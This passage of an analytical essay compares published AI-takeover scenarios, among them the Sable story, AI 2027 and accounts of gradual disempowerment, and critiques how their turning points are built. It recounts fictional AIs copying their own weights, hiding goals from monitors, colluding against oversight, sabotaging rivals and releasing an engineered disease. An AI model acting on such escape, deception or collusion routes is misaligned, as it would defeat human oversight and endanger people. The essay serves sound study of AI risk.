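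Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers a few days later. Copies of Sable begin to coordinate, steal the file that contains it and start an unmonitored copy elsewhere. After about five months of gathering money, helpers and influence, Sable treats other AIs as the main threat. It sabotages rival companies but can't reach some military laboratories that have no outside connections. It then causes an outbreak of an engineered disease. People desperate for cures give it computing power, and robots replace the workers who die.

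Three years after the first night, Sable learns to redesign itself without changing its goals and quickly becomes superintelligent. The remaining humans die, either because it kills them or because its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Sable's many copies amount to one AI actor because training has given them the same plan. The reason for Sable's timing is almost the opposite of Consensus-1's. Sable acts before it is sure of winning because waiting would give a competitor time to appear, while the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* remove that danger by making a deal. The timing of the decisive act therefore depends heavily on what a scenario assumes about rivals.

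The point of no return depends on who is trying to reverse events. Galvanic lost its chance when a copy of Sable started running outside the company's control. Governments could presumably still have shut down the largest data centres then, if they had known, and Sable still needed people to maintain its machines. After the outbreak, shutting Sable down would have meant giving up the cures, so for humanity the outbreak was probably the point of no return.

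The outbreak is the most visible event in the story, but the characters don't see it as a defection. The authorities arrest a researcher, and records show that the researcher's own AI model had warned against the experiment. Some details of the outbreak don't matter to the argument, such as the bagpipes that neighbours play on a dare from an AI cult, which help the disease to spread.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares predict

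Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as an illustration of their arguments, not a forecast. On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They started the story in the near future because a later start would have required inventing more technology, but they are uncertain when such a situation might arise. They describe Sable's route as an arbitrary choice among many, and say the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case".

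Their actual prediction is the ending. They argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because almost every path may lead to the same place. According to SuperSummary, the end of the story compares superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, whose opponent can't predict its moves but can predict the result.

This is a good answer to someone who rejects the conclusion because one of Sable's tricks seems unlikely. But the story can't show that other paths end the same way, since it follows only one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, but that would depend on how many assumptions the stories shared.

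The chess comparison also assumes much of what is in dispute. We know that Stockfish wins from its record over an enormous number of games, in which both sides start with the same pieces. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete against humanity, and humans would start with advantages such as control of the power stations. *AI 2027* uses a similar comparison to explain why its predictions of what very capable AIs would do are so uncertain. The two uses are compatible, since a player can be sure of losing without knowing how. Even so, *AI 2027* includes an ending in which companies go on to build superhuman AI and humans keep control.

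Barnett and colleagues object that the book relies on parables and a long fictional story where readers would expect evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede that the story isn't evidence. They rest their case on the first part of the book, so whether Sable's plan is plausible doesn't affect the strength of that case.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the middle of the story was deliberately made slow and easy to follow. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable could have become superintelligent almost at once. The piece calls this entirely plausible but says it would have seemed less so in fiction. If this account is right, the desire to tell a believable story made the takeover more gradual than the argument required, which is the opposite of the bias usually suspected in scenarios with sharp turning points.

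The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also fits the storytelling convention of evenly matched opponents. The book's website says that the story depicts the company Galvanic as fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable", the AI. This choice also makes the argument stronger, because an AI that can get past a careful company could probably get past a careless one.

### Whether the takeover needs a sudden jump

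The best-known criticism of Sable comes from Scott Alexander, who has a stake in the comparison because he helped write *AI 2027*. In *Book Review* (2025), Alexander objects to "parallel scaling", the technique that makes Sable more intelligent when it runs on more chips. Nothing quite like it seems to exist, and it lets one AI go from safe to dangerous in a night, when the story would otherwise involve many AIs improving over several years. Alexander calls this a "deus ex machina" and argues that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defended the technique at length if they think it likely, or else left it out.

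Alexander also suspects that they added the hacking and the disease to make it believable that people would hand the economy to an AI. In the early 2000s, critics thought nobody would be foolish enough to do that. Alexander thinks companies will now do it without any plague, because it will make them money, so in his view the outbreak is a turning point invented to answer an outdated objection.

Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, made the broader complaint that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, was disappointed by the review but granted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Alexander had done a reasonable job of probing the disagreements.

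On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares in effect reply to Alexander by sketching a scenario that doesn't need parallel scaling or any other breakthrough. AI slowly spreads through the economy and often does things nobody quite intended, but people keep finding ways to patch the problems. Then, on an ordinary Tuesday, the world passes the point after which coordinated AIs would succeed if they tried to push humans aside.

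The Tuesday version has a point of no return but no attack, and nobody would notice anything that day. It requires many AIs to be able to coordinate against people, instead of the new kind of scaling that Sable's night requires. Someone who expects the AIs to compete, or to report one another, has no reason to accept this version.

The video channel AI in Context ran something like a deletion test when it retold Sable's story in a 40-minute film. In the book, Sable reasons in long lists of numbers and has more than a trillion such thoughts overnight. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the film's Sable has no parallel scaling and runs as separate copies. It also reasons in text, as most current systems do, and the danger remains. AI in Context concludes that a risky scenario may not need a major change in how AI works.

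This result is weaker than it looks, because a scriptwriter can reach any ending. *AI 2027*, in which Agent-3 and its successors also think in a form that people can't read, expects that deleting this detail would matter a great deal. It says that if AIs were still thinking mostly in honest English when they automated AI research, people would notice bad goals much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. A scriptwriter who has Sable plan its escape in plain text has to explain why nobody reads the text in time.

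### Barak's comparison

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compared the two scenarios in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). He found *AI 2027* much more realistic than Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a series of increasingly capable systems, which it places in believable companies and security institutions.

Smaller jumps are a good reason to think a scenario more likely, because they leave less to explain. Believable institutions are a weaker reason, because details like a committee's 6–4 vote or a worried chief executive make the story resemble real life, but each could be wrong. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that readers are bad at noticing this.

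Barak's comparison concerns how AI becomes capable more than how suddenly it attacks. The attack in *AI 2027* is at least as sudden as Sable's, since most of its victims die within hours, whereas Sable's disease kills people over years. The AI's abilities in *AI 2027* don't grow slowly in absolute terms either. Agent-4 appears in September, and humans have lost control by about December. The *AI 2027* team thinks progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower, which would stretch those three months to fifteen. Rivals might catch up in that time, and the safety team would have another year to find out what Agent-4 was doing.

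Barak doesn't rule out *AI 2027* but thinks recent evidence has made it less likely. Current models lie, cut corners and disobey instructions, but their failures usually relate to the task, a pattern Barak calls "bounded misalignment". A model may satisfy the letter of a request, or ignore an obvious limit because it is too eager to finish, but it doesn't generally pretend to work on the task while pursuing an unrelated goal.

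AIs may be able to monitor one another. If three monitors each miss 30 per cent of problems and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same problem less than 3 per cent of the time. But adding monitors is useless if they collude with the system they watch, as Agent-4 does with Agent-5. The same objection applies to U3, which hides its goals behind good behaviour.

Barak expects some warning before models start to scheme, partly because they can already carry out long plans. Barak cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry and whose summarized reasoning ran to more than 45,000 words. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument would answer that a patient schemer would also look harmless. Barak's response is to monitor models throughout training to catch scheming before they are good at hiding it. That works only if models go through a stage at which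 they scheme but hide it poorly. *AI 2027* includes such a stage, since Agent-4's behaviour reveals its scheming, but Sable passes through it in one night.

Barak's own guess is that if AI goes badly, there won't be a single event or cause to blame.

### How many AIs there are

*AI 2027* treats hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 as one agent, on the grounds that the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organisation and that an individual copy doesn't care whether it gets shut down. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the copies' shared memory. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. The takeover therefore depends on communication between the copies, and the scenario explains both how they communicate and how people might stop them.

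It covers competing companies in less detail. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project, changes this premise because several companies seemed to be close together at the start of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals that are only a month behind. An AI with competitors that close would have to defeat them, make a deal with them or risk losing to them, so it might not be able to wait until 2030.

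Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed adding many more AIs as a defence, arguing that individuals need AI that runs on their own machines and is explicitly loyal to them. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, although OpenBrain thinks it has. He added that academics or small companies might solve the problem for a human-level AI in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AIs might have sabotaged their work.

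Kokotajlo's reply is consistent with the plot, but it makes the whole scenario depend on how hard alignment is. If people can make weaker AIs loyal before December 2027, Buterin's proposal could help even though Agent-4 is disloyal. Personal AIs might not defeat a superintelligence, but they could warn officials who would otherwise take all their advice from Agent-5.

### Which moments the outcomes depend on

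The table shows where the main turning points come from and what would probably happen without them.

| Moment | Source | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The committee votes 6–4 | Mostly the plot, which needs a branch point | Humans probably still lose control |
| Agent-5 serves Agent-4 | Premises: AIs do the research and hide their goals | Humans may keep control |
| Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | A premise, that it cares nothing for people; the date comes from the plot | Humans survive but have no power |
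| U3 secretly controls its creators' infrastructure | Premises: one leading AI that improves fast and waits | Its creators can still switch it off |
| Sable changes overnight | Mostly the plot, through an invented kind of scaling | A slower takeover remains possible if AIs coordinate |
| The disease breaks out | The plot, although rival AIs supply a motive | Sable needs another way to gain power, or much faster self-improvement |
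| Sable becomes superintelligent | A premise about fast capability growth | Extinction is much less certain |

Removing one event from a scenario can make another more important. Yudkowsky and Soares can remove the outbreak because they think Sable might have made itself superintelligent immediately. Alexander can remove it because he thinks companies might voluntarily give AI control of the economy. A reader who doubts both possibilities has to keep the outbreak, which then needs a much better argument than the story gives. If none of the three happens, Sable is an escaped program with some stolen money that still depends on people to keep its computers running.

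## Published scenarios in which control slips away gradually

In *AI 2027* and the Sable story, an AI takes control from people who would have refused to give it up. In gradual scenarios, people mostly hand over control bit by bit, so there may be no attack to examine, although four of the five main gradual accounts end suddenly. The important steps are those where somebody could still have refused. A scenario that skips such a step, or doesn't explain why nobody refused, may contain a hidden turning point.

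### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), the starting point for much of this discussion, has two parts. In the first, companies and governments rely on AI systems that learn by trial and error, which works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn in the same way to help him decide whether he should, because nobody can quickly measure whether he decided well. An AI that works for the police will get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and may suppress complaints.

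For a while, people fix these problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for that, so people leave the choice of measures to AI as well, and the same problem arises in how the AI chooses them. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for some time.

Voters and governments could still refuse at this stage. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will be poorly directed because people have only a vague sense of what is wrong. He also expects some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. This explains why a state that refuses alone would fail, but not why the largest states couldn't slow down together, since none of them would then fall behind the others.

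The second part ends with a breakdown. Training may happen to produce AI systems that seek influence, and these systems will do well in tests because good results bring them more influence. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they cooperate until it is safe to stop, which in this scenario is when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, which could lead many separate systems to fail at the same time without having planned it. In a quieter version, military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order.

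Vox had some excuse for leaving the armies out of its account of this story. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, objected that Christiano's wording made readers think no robot army would seize control. Christiano agreed that the first part was "misleading" in one respect, since he expects a robot takeover soon after the period that part describes, perhaps within about a year. He had left the takeover out because he thought people would have lost their last chance to act well before any robots attacked, and he wanted readers to focus on that chance.

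On Christiano's assumptions, humans have already lost control when the omitted takeover happens, so it is not a hidden turning point. But leaving it out makes the decline look slower and easier to survive than he believes it would be. The first part even ends with a sentence about humans spreading through the stars, which Christiano later singled out as the worst example of this. If people have only a year or so to change course, that year is itself close to being a turning point.

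In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a version without a takeover. People delegate work to roughly 100 billion AI workers, until they can't get it done any other way and the AIs could stop them from taking it back. By then, AIs do almost everything in the world and don't want to reverse the change. This scenario has a point of no return, but no single act causes it.

### Institutions that stop needing people

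In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues say they think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and shop, but mainly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, other states could become more like oil states.

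Culture has also depended on people. An idea that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, but if AIs produce and spread ideas, a harmful one could survive without human followers.

None of this requires an AI to plan a takeover. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes it harder to give the work back to people later. In the grid example, this would explain why nobody trained new engineers when the old ones retired.

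Kulveit and colleagues also explain why solving a problem in one area may cause trouble in another. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people have enough to live on. But they also lose political power, because they depend on the government's payments and it no longer needs their taxes.

A revolt would be the most obvious way to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why it would fail, though the reason depends on timing. Soldiers and police officers can disobey orders, so governments have had to keep them loyal. Machines might not disobey, and AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

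One of the paper's graphs shows wages rising in the early years of automation, then collapsing before AI can do every job. We would expect people to revolt when wages collapse. The revolt might succeed if human soldiers still guard the government, but it probably won't if machines have replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss wages and the security forces separately, although the outcome may depend on which changes first. The replacement of soldiers is the best candidate for a hidden turning point in their account, but it could also be slow, since an army might take twenty years to automate.

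They leave open the possibility that the process they describe may have thresholds. Their questions for future research include finding the points beyond which people's influence would be critically weakened.

### Slow damage and a sudden end

Some accounts of gradual loss of control include a sudden event in their definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as not caused by any single agent or defining event, but its definition also includes small disruptions that build up until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

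*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the same combination, calling the risk "accumulative". In this "boiling frog" account, damage from many AI systems spreads between the economy, politics and the military until even a modest shock could cause a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake images and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional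 conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario explains some failures to change course. For example, political obstacles and corporate resistance to taxes prevent an adequate basic income. Elsewhere in the paper, citizens who resist surveillance provoke their governments into more of it. But the cyberattack is a hidden turning point. Kasirzadeh calls it "orchestrated" without saying who planned it, what they wanted, or why the defences failed on three continents.

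The attack is also too big for the argument it illustrates. Blackouts on three continents could do terrible harm even to a healthy society, so a reader can't tell how much the years of decline contributed. A software fault that cut power in one country would have illustrated the argument better, because if that led to a worldwide collapse, the accumulated damage would clearly have mattered.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity losing its future. She answers that the modern world is much more connected, and points to COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a crisis spreads but not why nobody could recover from it, and most economies did recover from the pandemic.

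Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a shorter and tenser decline in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025). At least three companies are within six months of one another, and progress from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. AI systems often deceive their users or try to switch off safeguards, but never do enough damage to convince companies or governments to stop using them. Several dangers then become serious at the same time:

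- a war between countries that fear one another's AI
- a malicious group or state that uses AI to cause large-scale harm, such as a pandemic
- a company that becomes too powerful for any government to control
- a country that uses superintelligence to dominate the others
- an AI that takes control for itself.

At least one of these leads to an irreversible catastrophe. Only the last is a decisive moment of defection, and it needs the same kind of argument as the takeover in *AI 2027*. Hobbhahn admits that he has no exact story of how things go wrong.

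*Gradual Disempowerment* mostly explains why refusing would fail, but Hobbhahn is much more specific about why people in charge wouldn't try. Companies need to satisfy investors who will pay for the next round of computing power. Politicians want economic growth, and military leaders worry more about a rival's AI than about their own. Voters dislike AI but don't make it their main issue, at least at first. Afterwards, everyone can say that somebody else's decisions left them no choice.

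These pressures make a catastrophe more likely, but not certain. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the start of the First World War and to the Cold War, which didn't lead to a world war. Any one of the five dangers would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so removing one doesn't make the scenario's world safe.

Barak also compares the "hot mess", his name for a bad outcome with no single cause, to the First World War. No country intended a four-year world war, but long-standing tensions and one immediate trigger produced it. He sketches how AI might lead to something similar.

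In this example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and their opposition slows data centre construction. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government restricts new models to use in the laboratories and for national security. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and cannot resist striking first.

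The story ends just before the strike that would turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe. Without the strike, the world is unequal and frightened, but people could still negotiate or change their governments. The strike is the clearest hidden turning point in the five accounts. Barak compares the situation to the race to build the hydrogen bomb, in which neither side struck first. For the strike to be convincing, the example would need to include a reason for a leader to expect to escape retaliation. Elsewhere in the essay, Barak suggests that nuclear powers might want to use their weapons before AI-based defences became too good.

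### The missing resistance

Jedlička's complaint about the lack of resistance mainly concerns the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. In Barak's example, many people do resist AI, though their resistance makes matters worse.

Jedlička's point is that every feedback loop in these accounts increases the danger. For example, job losses make AI companies richer, the companies use their money to influence politics, and the new policies lead to more job losses. A second loop could run in the opposite direction, with job losses angering voters, who elect a government that restricts AI, so that fewer people lose their jobs. A model that leaves out the second loop will show steady decline whether or not that is what would happen.

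Jedlička thinks the omission comes from technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He gives several reasons to expect a less regular path. People act on their beliefs about AI even when those beliefs are wrong, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers think it is about to. Workers may organise against AI, for example, if they blame it for layoffs that bad management caused. Countries with different laws and institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds, so people might lose control in one country and keep it in another.

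Small decisions can have lasting effects too. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over how far apart the rails should be. Jedlička expects early choices about how to train AI and who may use it to have similarly lasting effects on later systems.

Jedlička draws his main historical evidence from collective action. English textile workers, the Luddites, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI development, and creative-industry unions have struck over its use. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He also expects some people to become attached to AI companions while others resent AI for limiting their freedom, which could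 deepen the conflict.

These processes could make history branch, reverse or jump. Jedlička calls one such jump a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI transforms the world. A social singularity happens when people react to the approach of that threshold strongly enough to change how AI develops, and it can come before the technological one. For example, if most people in 2031 expected superintelligence within two years, a general strike could close the data centres and a new government could take over the AI companies. This would change the future of AI within weeks, without a jump in the technology itself.

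This brings the turning point back into the gradual scenario, with humans as the ones who act. People might still stop the technology, or the warnings might fail and superintelligence arrive anyway. A government that crushed the revolt could even strengthen the existing order for decades.

Jedlička argues convincingly that there would be conflict, but less convincingly that it would change the outcome. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and mechanised textile production continued. The law of 1846 affected the track width of British railways, but Britain would have had railways anyway. Both examples are compatible with a future in which people fight over AI for years and still lose control. Jedlička also allows that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that AI systems might still attempt a takeover.

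He also slightly overstates what the two accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh draws the path of accumulating risk as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries. In a note, she says it is an open problem how to recognise when corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues mention strikes, boycotts and revolution, and give reasons why each might stop working. It would be fairer to complain that they discuss the failure of resistance only briefly, although their conclusion depends on it.

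The social singularity has a similar gap, because Jedlička doesn't specify when a movement would be strong enough to redirect AI. He stresses that revolutions are very hard to predict. A writer who simply added a successful uprising in 2034 would be inventing a turning point. To justify it, the writer would have to explain who organised the uprising, how they avoided surveillance, and why other countries didn't carry on developing AI.

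### Would leaders let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues published their paper more than a year before Jedlička's critique, but they have answered a related objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose their power. He argues that only a few dozen people control the leading companies and states. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson can more easily imagine ordinary people losing power to this group than all of humanity losing it to AI.

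Davidson also points out that a slow process gives people time to understand a problem and respond to it with help from AI, and he doubts that the process could stay slow. The most distinctive version of the scenario requires AI systems that don't try to seize power but still don't look after human interests properly. He argues that millions of AIs thinking more than 100 times as fast as people would probably solve that problem over several years, unless they were deliberately sabotaging the work. Shulman had raised a similar objection to Christiano's first part. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and that people who could no longer repair it would soon lose nearly everything. If they are right, the long decline would soon turn into either recovery or takeover, and a scenario that showed neither would leave out a turning point.

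Kulveit replied to Davidson online that a government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution, rather than the person nominally in charge. He gave the example of the British tax office, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has little say in how the government spends it. The example shows that someone can keep a title while losing power, but the British monarchy did not lose its power quietly. Its decline took centuries and had several turning points, including the beheading of Charles I by Parliament's supporters in 1649 and James II's loss of the throne in 1688.

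A co-author offered a more convincing mechanism. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain that brings wealth and power for a hundred years, after which an AI takes over. Any leader who refuses immediately loses ground to rivals who accept. The leaders could all refuse together, but they would have to agree on how to share the benefits of cooperating, and there may be no obviously fair way to do that. Truthful advisers don't help much here, because the leaders already know what they are giving up.

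Davidson also tried to make the strongest version of the argument. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who worry about those risks start fewer AI companies, so they control less of the economy each year. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. But he guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

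### How people can lose control without a decisive act

People can resist a change without affecting it. Suppose ten shipping companies employ human dispatchers, and one replaces them with AI and cuts its prices by 5 per cent. Six others copy it. The remaining three refuse, lose their customers and close within a few years. All the surviving companies now use AI, and no single company's decision would have changed that.

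A gradual scenario built on this kind of competition has to explain why nobody made a rule for all ten companies, though it doesn't need a decisive act. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more money a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and that a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind. A treaty could solve this problem. If governments nearly agreed on one and the talks collapsed in their final week, that week would be a turning point, but there might be no turning point if serious talks never started.

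Critics who demand a date for the loss of control assume that there is one, which is part of the disagreement. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risks to greenhouse gases, where each emission makes little difference but the total can do irreversible damage. Climate scientists aren't expected to identify which tonne of carbon dioxide caused the damage, but they do estimate how much warming different quantities would cause.

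Gradual scenarios could include similar estimates. The grid story, for example, could include an estimate that the country can't take back control once fewer than 50 people know how to run the grid by hand, probably between 2036 and 2041. Readers could then check how many people still have that skill, even though the story gives no exact day when control is lost.

In the comments on Kulveit's essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one reader asks for someone to work through what the state and democracy might look like after five years of cheap AI labour. Another replies that any particular story is very unlikely, and gives a probability of 0.1 per cent to anything like their own scenario. Such a story would still be useful, because its writer would have to decide whether the army automates before wages collapse.

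The essay's title refers to a habit that a commenter describes as assuming that another field will solve the problem. For instance, an economist may expect the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist expects culture to protect democracy. This is a fair criticism of people who dismiss gradual scenarios without checking whether these safeguards would work, but it would be just as careless to assume that every safeguard will fail because each one could.

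In *Gradual Disempowerment* and Christiano's interview, competition explains how humans could lose control without a turning point. That explanation works only if no group of states can enforce a common rule, and if AI systems remain flawed for years without improving or seizing power. Kasirzadeh's general argument also wouldn't need the huge cyberattack in her scenario if she showed that a much smaller shock would be enough. Barak's example needs the first strike, and Hobbhahn's needs at least one of its five disasters, so both depend on someone committing a sudden act.

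## How scenario authors work and how they check themselves

There are no experiments on AI scenario writers, so the best evidence about their habits is what they say about their own work. *AI 2027* says the most about how it was written. Its team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then threw that draft away and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending.

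Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, gave more detail to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Five people worked on the scenario full-time for more than half a year. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play wargames and took ideas from them. They had a draft by December 2024, and more than 100 people commented on it. Scott Alexander then rewrote it several times to make it more entertaining. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits four other people with the content and Alexander with putting it into "an engaging style".

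Kokotajlo thinks most fiction is a dangerous guide to the future, because its authors want to entertain people or prove a point. He says his team only tried to guess what would happen. He also finds that writing year by year makes him notice things he would otherwise miss. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that once one company is clearly ahead, its rivals have a new reason to call for safety regulation.

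### What this testimony is worth

Writing forwards, as the team says it did, makes one kind of bias less likely, because authors have less opportunity to leave out anything that doesn't lead to a chosen ending. But an honest best guess can still be biased, as the forecasters' estimates in Istanbul were.

Starting again doesn't show whether the timing of the loss of control came from the research either, because the team already knew how the first draft ended and might have repeated that ending without meaning to. A better test would be to give the same research to a second group that had never seen the draft. If both groups put the loss of control at about the same point, that timing probably came from the research.

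For the hopeful ending, the team started from the same branch point (where a scenario with several endings splits) but asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control, so this time it was aiming at an ending. The question was reasonable, but the answer is a conditional forecast, and readers who see the two endings side by side may think they are equally likely.

The sharp moments in *AI 2027* may come more from a commitment to being concrete than from a love of drama. The team starts its wargames in April 2027 of the story because that is the last period for which it feels it can make anything like a robust prediction. The committee votes on Agent-4 six months later, and humans lose control about two months after that. The team could have stopped earlier and written only that a very intelligent AI would find some way to win, but it thought this would waste much of the project's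 value. Authors who commit to being concrete have to choose a specific vote, month and weapon, even when they have little reason to prefer those choices to others.

Writing forwards can also remove shocks from a scenario. Suppose a scenario has ten periods, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of a shock such as a war, a market crash or a botched takeover attempt. A writer who always chooses the more likely outcome will include no shocks, even though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. This method favours long smooth stretches and leaves out the failed takeovers that people might learn from. A shock appears only if the writer judges it the most likely next step or departs from the method.

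The team also offered outsiders $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Gary Marcus, whom the team thanks for reviewing the text, later published a critique. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that a contest for alternative scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them weak. He found one implausible because life is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over, and another because a speech by the Pope leads to global governance.

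Kokotajlo's verdict on the data centre story is the opposite of what we would expect from a judge who likes sudden takeovers. But he objected to its lack of build-up, and *AI 2027* also has a sudden attack, after a long build-up. The prize is also an imperfect check on bias, since the team decides which scenarios win and will tend to reward stories it already finds plausible. The team gives Clymer's takeover story as one example of work that would qualify.

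Sun also lists critics who object to the form itself. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, for instance, argue that *AI 2027* obscures how much influence people have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Kokotajlo accepts that a story can create an illusion of certainty, and says this exact scenario is extremely unlikely. To remedy this, he wants people to write more branches.

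### Scenario scrutiny

In 2025 the AI Futures Project turned its way of working into a test for policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If they can't, the proposal probably has a serious flaw, but writing such a story is only a minimum requirement.

A scenario writer starts by repeatedly asking what happens next. Suppose AI takes over all office work and the government retrains office workers for manual jobs. AI researchers may then solve robotics, and the manual jobs would disappear too. Gwern Branwen asks the same question of people who want America to beat China to human-level AI. If America wins by a year, does it spend that year sabotaging Chinese data centres, negotiating, or enjoying faster growth until China catches up?

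The writer then checks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. For example, two countries that sign an AI treaty will probably look for ways around it. A reader objected that this makes leaders too rational, arguing that Donald Trump's tariffs didn't follow from any obvious national interest and that an insult on television might change American policy more than a new strategic fact. The AI Futures Project accepts that people sometimes act against their interests, but wants the writer to explain why. This rule is useful for turning points because it stops the writer from using a leader's unexplained whim to produce whatever event the plot needs.

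When writers find an inconsistency, they go back and fix it. The project did this when it added a crash programme for verification technology to its story about an American and Chinese pause, and the fix also changed the project's real-world policy priorities.

A repair like this can expose a hidden turning point. Suppose the pause requires the technology, which has a 40 per cent chance of being ready in time, and the two countries have a 50 per cent chance of agreeing if it is ready. The probability of a pause is 20 per cent in both drafts, but someone who read only the first, which didn't mention the technology, might have thought it was 50 per cent.

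Scenario scrutiny would improve both versions of the grid story. In the seizure version, technicians with keys would drive to the switching stations on Sunday night, so the author would have to explain how the AI systems stop them. In the decline version, the author would have to explain why no opposition party campaigns to put people back in charge, even though that could win votes. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance is similar.

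The method is less useful against invented turning points. An author could give the Sunday seizure a consistent cause and aftermath even though nothing in the argument favours a seizure over a decline. Each repair would make the story more convincing, perhaps even to the author. The AI Futures Project says the biggest risk of writing a scenario is perhaps anchoring on it, or treating one best guess as the only future worth planning for. In a footnote, it warns that the simulation heuristic may also lead authors to overestimate how likely their scenario is.

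Scenarios also take longer to read than a list of principles, and they don't show which details matter or how sure the author is of each. The project recommends footnotes, outside reviewers and several scenarios with different starting conditions. However, working through several scenarios led Tetlock's experts to give inflated probabilities.

Another of the project's footnotes suggests that people who propose a modest policy ask how much they had to change their main scenario before the policy made a difference. To help catch invented turning points, someone writing a takeover story could similarly ask how much they would have to change it to prevent the takeover. If giving one engineer a spare key would be enough, the story needs a much better argument for the takeover.

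### Plan A and its decisive moments

The most ambitious use of this approach is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040.

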